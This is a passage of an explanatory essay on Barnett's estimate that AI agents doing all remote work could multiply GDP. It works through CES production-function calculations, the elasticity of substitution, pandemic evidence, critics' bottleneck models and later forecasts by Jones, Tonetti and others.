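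The conditional question also does not address whether employers would use agents for everything the agents can do. An agent might draft a flawless contract in a country where only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, and some parents will pay for a human tutor even if software teaches just as well. If Barnett assumed that AI replaces people in all remote work, he would be making assumptions about laws and customers as well as technology.

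His condition is met only when agents can do all remote work, but agents are improving unevenly. For years they might write most business reports but produce few usable videos, and an estimate for complete automation gives little guidance about that period. Physical work may also change in the meantime. The hardest remote tasks include designing robots and writing the software that controls them, so agents that could do all remote work could also speed up the automation of work that people can't do from home.

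## From a share of remote work to an effect on GDP

Dingel and Neiman warned that their shares of jobs and wages don't translate directly into a share of output, chiefly because remote and on-site work complement each other. An architect can draw plans at home, but the plans are of little use while building sites are closed.

The same dependence limits what AI could add. If software drew a thousand times as many plans but the number of builders stayed the same, the number of houses built would not rise a thousandfold. So before Barnett could turn his estimate of the share of tasks that can be done remotely into an effect on GDP, he had to decide how well extra remote work makes up for a shortage of other work.

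### The production function

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another in production by a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Barnett used a common formula for output, the CES production function, whose initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is total output, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of non-remote work. A is general productivity, so doubling A doubles output. The weight on remote work is α, which Barnett set at 0.34, his figure for the share of tasks that people can do remotely. The exponent ρ is another way to express the elasticity σ. An elasticity of 0.5 means that ρ is −1, and an elasticity of 10 means that ρ is 0.9.

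AI agents that can do all remote work would increase R enormously, while N would grow only if displaced people moved into non-remote jobs. If σ is below 1, remote work earns a shrinking share of income as it becomes abundant, and non-remote work becomes a bottleneck that limits output no matter how much remote work is added. Barnett's example is farming, which made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies and is now 1 to 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is above 1, remote work becomes more important as it gets cheaper, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

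### Working through the numbers

The following calculations are illustrative and start from an economy in which Y, A, R and N all equal 1. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As AI labour increases R without limit, 0.34/R shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.66, a gain of only 52 percent. Ten times as much remote work is enough to raise output by 44 percent.

Displaced workers can raise the ceiling by taking non-remote jobs. If half of them do, a group equal to 17 percent of the original workforce joins the 66 percent already in those jobs, which increases N by about 26 percent and raises the ceiling to about 1.9. If all of them do, the ceiling rises to 2.3. Both figures assume that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as the people already doing them.

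When the elasticity σ is 10, output has no ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in remote work raises it about 300 times. The table shows the effect of the same increase for other elasticities, first using Barnett's 34 percent and then using 46 percent, Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of wages earned in jobs people can do from home. These examples all assume that nobody changes jobs.

| σ | Output with α = 0.34 | Output with α = 0.46 |
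|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 times | 1.17 times |
| 0.5 | 1.51 times | 1.85 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 24 times |
| 4 | 241 times | 358 times |
| 10 | 303 times | 423 times |

A share of pay suits this formula better than a count of tasks, because α in the starting economy equals the share of income that goes to remote work. But the choice of share affects output far less than the elasticity, σ. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the share from 34 to 46 percent increases output by about a fifth, whereas raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 10 multiplies output by 200. Output changes most steeply around σ = 1 and differs comparatively little between σ = 4 and σ = 10.

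Barnett's article for Epoch AI presents two scenarios, both of which assume that about half of displaced workers move to non-remote tasks. In the pessimistic scenario, with an elasticity of 0.5, American GDP roughly doubles. In the optimistic scenario, with an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold if the remote workforce grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Barnett considers the optimistic scenario more likely and a tenfold expansion probable. Over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of about 7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase would mean more than 25 percent.

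A workforce that large would consist of tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Barnett estimates that running ten billion continuously would take the equivalent of about 250 million NVIDIA H100 chips, which he thinks the industry could supply in the early 2030s. Under the formula, the digital workers would be hugely valuable if σ is well above 1, but most of them would add almost nothing if σ is 0.5.

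### What 2020 showed about the elasticity

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work within weeks, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people stopped working altogether, and he thinks their absence may explain most of the fall. He argues that output should have dropped much further if remote and non-remote tasks were strong complements.

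He also fitted the CES function to American data from 2008 onwards and got an elasticity of 12.9. He advises taking that number "with a huge grain of salt", since the model isn't robust and covers only one country. He relies instead on the broader observation that output held up.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, points out that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, so their success is little evidence about cleaning, surgery or firefighting, which did not move online. The American government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, and Barnett's calculation does not account for this. Both problems push his estimate of σ upwards.

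Another difficulty is that moving a task isn't the same as replacing it. An accountant who worked from the kitchen table in May 2020 did the same accounts as before, which shows that the location of the work was flexible. But σ measures whether more accounting could make up for less bricklaying. The change in 2020 was also small compared with Barnett's scenario. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers working wholly from home rose about fourfold between February and May, while Barnett considers the effect of remote work growing a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

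Barnett acknowledges another possible explanation for 2020. A very large share of work may have been doable remotely all along, and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. In that case, output held up because α is high, whatever the value of σ. He replies that this hardly matters, because AI could then take over more work, so the effect on GDP would still be very large.

The formula only partly supports him. If remote work has a share of 60 percent and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times current output. It rises to about 4.4 times if half the displaced workers find equally productive non-remote jobs. That would be a very large gain, but a tenfold increase at this elasticity, without anyone changing jobs, would require remote work to have a share of 90 percent.

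*AI and productivity* (2025), a blog post by haskelecon, quotes an example in which the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suppose that cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of value added. That figure is generous for remote work's share, because cognitive work includes much that people can't do from home, such as examining a patient.

### Skilled workers, food and the lowest plausible value

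GDP figures from the pandemic are contentious, partly because they may have missed a fall in the quality of services, so Barnett also looked for alternatives. One is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, for which he cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 3, but the meta-analysis found that journals had favoured low ones, and it put the true value closer to 4.

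An elasticity of 4 would be enough for Barnett's optimistic result. But skilled work and remote work are different categories. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the operating theatre, while mail clerks count as able to work from home. Estimates from past changes in the number of graduates are also limited evidence about the effects of a thousandfold increase in one kind of labour.

Barnett based his pessimistic value of 0.5 on food, which is about as hard to replace as anything people buy, since a starving person can't make do with more housing or a better refrigerator. Studies still often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at around 0.5, because people with more money buy better food rather than just more of it. He therefore treats 0.5 as a lower bound.

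The critic traced that number to a paper on inflation targeting in developing countries, which used values from 0.34 to 0.6 that seemed to be based more on intuition than on estimates. Studies of production often find much lower values. One influential calibration, by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, uses 0.9 for consumers choosing between the products of different industries, but only 0.001 for firms choosing between the inputs they buy from other industries, since a bakery, for example, can't replace flour with accounting software.

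Those are elasticities between products, not between remote and non-remote labour, so they don't supply a better number for Barnett's formula. Firms can also redesign their products over ten years in ways they can't within one. But these elasticities do cast doubt on 0.5 as the lowest possible σ, and the maximum gain in output shrinks quickly as σ falls below 0.5. At σ = 0.2, unlimited remote labour with a share of 34 percent would raise output by only 11 percent.

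### How a high elasticity can fall

The critic's main objection would apply even if Barnett had measured σ correctly. The CES function keeps σ constant, but in a real economy σ can change as remote work becomes abundant. Measurements from ordinary times can't rule this out, because σ has little effect on output when changes are small. If remote work had a share of 60 percent and became 30 percent more productive, output would rise by 16 percent with a σ of 0.5 and by 18 percent with a σ of 10.

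To show how σ could fall, the critic built a model with two firms, one doing accounting and the other bricklaying. Both use remote and non-remote work, but the accounting firm uses more remote work. Consumers buy both firms' products and switch easily between them, but within each firm, one kind of work can hardly replace the other (the elasticity of substitution is 0.01).

The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of these values, and the weights shift as remote work grows. At first, cheap remote labour makes accounting cheaper and customers switch to it, so remote work seems to replace non-remote work easily. Once accounting makes up nearly all production, customers have little left to switch from. The economy's elasticity then falls to the very low value inside the accounting firm, which still needs some people on site.

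In one version, remote work accounts for 75 percent of costs in accounting and 25 percent in bricklaying. The overall elasticity starts at 10.14, slightly above Barnett's optimistic value, but output stops growing at about 2.3 times its initial level because non-remote work starts at 58 percent of costs across the economy but only 25 percent in accounting. If all non-remote workers move to the accounting firm, they can support about 58/25, or 2.3, times as much output, and beyond that more AI labour adds no output.

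Those figures imply a starting share of 42 percent for remote work, although the critic says it matches Barnett's 34 percent. With a share of 34 percent and the same starting elasticity, output would level off at about 2.6 times its initial value, so the error doesn't affect the argument.

The critic's other versions are less pessimistic. In one, remote work makes up 99 percent of costs in accounting and 1 percent in bricklaying. Output rises about 50-fold, even though the elasticity inside each firm is again 0.01, because the accounting firm can expand with hardly anyone on site. The level at which output stalls therefore depends on how much hands-on work is still needed in the industries with the most remote work.

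Real industries look more like the version that stalls early. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can do 76 percent of jobs in finance and insurance from home and 22 percent in manufacturing, close to the critic's 75 and 25 percent. These are shares of jobs rather than costs, and finance firms might manage with fewer people on site if they had to. The model is also highly stylised, as the critic says, and only works if customers will swap bricklaying for accounting almost without limit. The model shows only that a high elasticity today is compatible with an early stall.

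Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed Epoch AI's GATE model, raised a related concern about its fixed parameter for how human labour and AI complement each other. He expects this relationship to change as AI improves. AI that first supports experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so the parameter could rise or fall.

Barnett corrected his graphs after the critic found an error in their starting values. The critic had also stressed how much depends on workers changing jobs, and the article now includes an assumption about this. It still concludes that tenfold growth is probable.

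### Later research on bottlenecks

Economists working on partial automation have mostly assumed elasticities below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the remaining human tasks "weak links" and expects large gains only after the vast majority of them are automated. As an example, he notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

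Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative results. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. The CES formula gives the same answer for a share of 0.5 and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2. At σ = 0.5, output would double. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the slow growth in Jones's results comes almost entirely from this choice of elasticity.

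Some evidence supports values below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study how machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950. In a January draft, they cite surveys of the elasticity between capital and labour with median estimates of around 0.5. They also note that the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

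The computer example is closer to Barnett's scenario than the food one, since it concerns a digital input that became almost free. But a faster computer still needed someone to operate it. An agent that also does the operator's job removes one of the weak links, so the agent's share of income needn't change in the same way as the computer's.

Their estimate of past growth is more directly relevant to automating only remote work. They asked how much productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks after 1950. In the March version, this would have eliminated 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Machines raised productivity mainly by taking over more tasks. If AI took over all remote work and automation then stopped, further improvements in AI would bring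 diminishing returns in the same way. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines took over and when.

Their forecasts depend on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In the January draft, they also considered a case in which machines never learn to do a small set of tasks. Growth then eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

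*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a similar result for physical work. Even with unlimited computing power, human labour remains necessary if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. But the paper assumes that such bottlenecks exist, which is much of what Barnett and his critics disagree about.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions whether bottlenecks would keep limiting output as much as Jones and Tonetti suppose. Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, but in practice a task that held back the whole economy would attract intense research. AI might also make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. For example, an electrician with an expert assistant in a headset might find faults faster. If such help made all non-remote workers 50 percent more productive, the ceiling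 at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.52 to about 2.3.

Barnett has another reason to expect more growth than his formula gives. The CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs only doubles output. But larger economies have historically also produced more inventions, and billions of digital workers could do research that raises A, the general productivity term. At σ = 0.5, with half the displaced workers moving, A would have to rise about fivefold for GDP to grow tenfold. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE produces surges in growth more easily than they expected.

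Barnett's formula also includes only labour, and adding other inputs could lower his estimate. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and the rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines and land. If those assets stayed fixed and were as hard to replace as non-remote work, remote tasks would make up about 20 percent of all inputs, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.26. Over a decade, though, a richer economy would build more machines and offices, which would raise the ceiling.

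Most forecasters expect far less growth than Barnett, at least in the near term. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, the median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. Both results are compatible with Barnett's estimate, which assumes AI can do all remote work, because the forecasters had to allow for the chance that it won't be able to soon.
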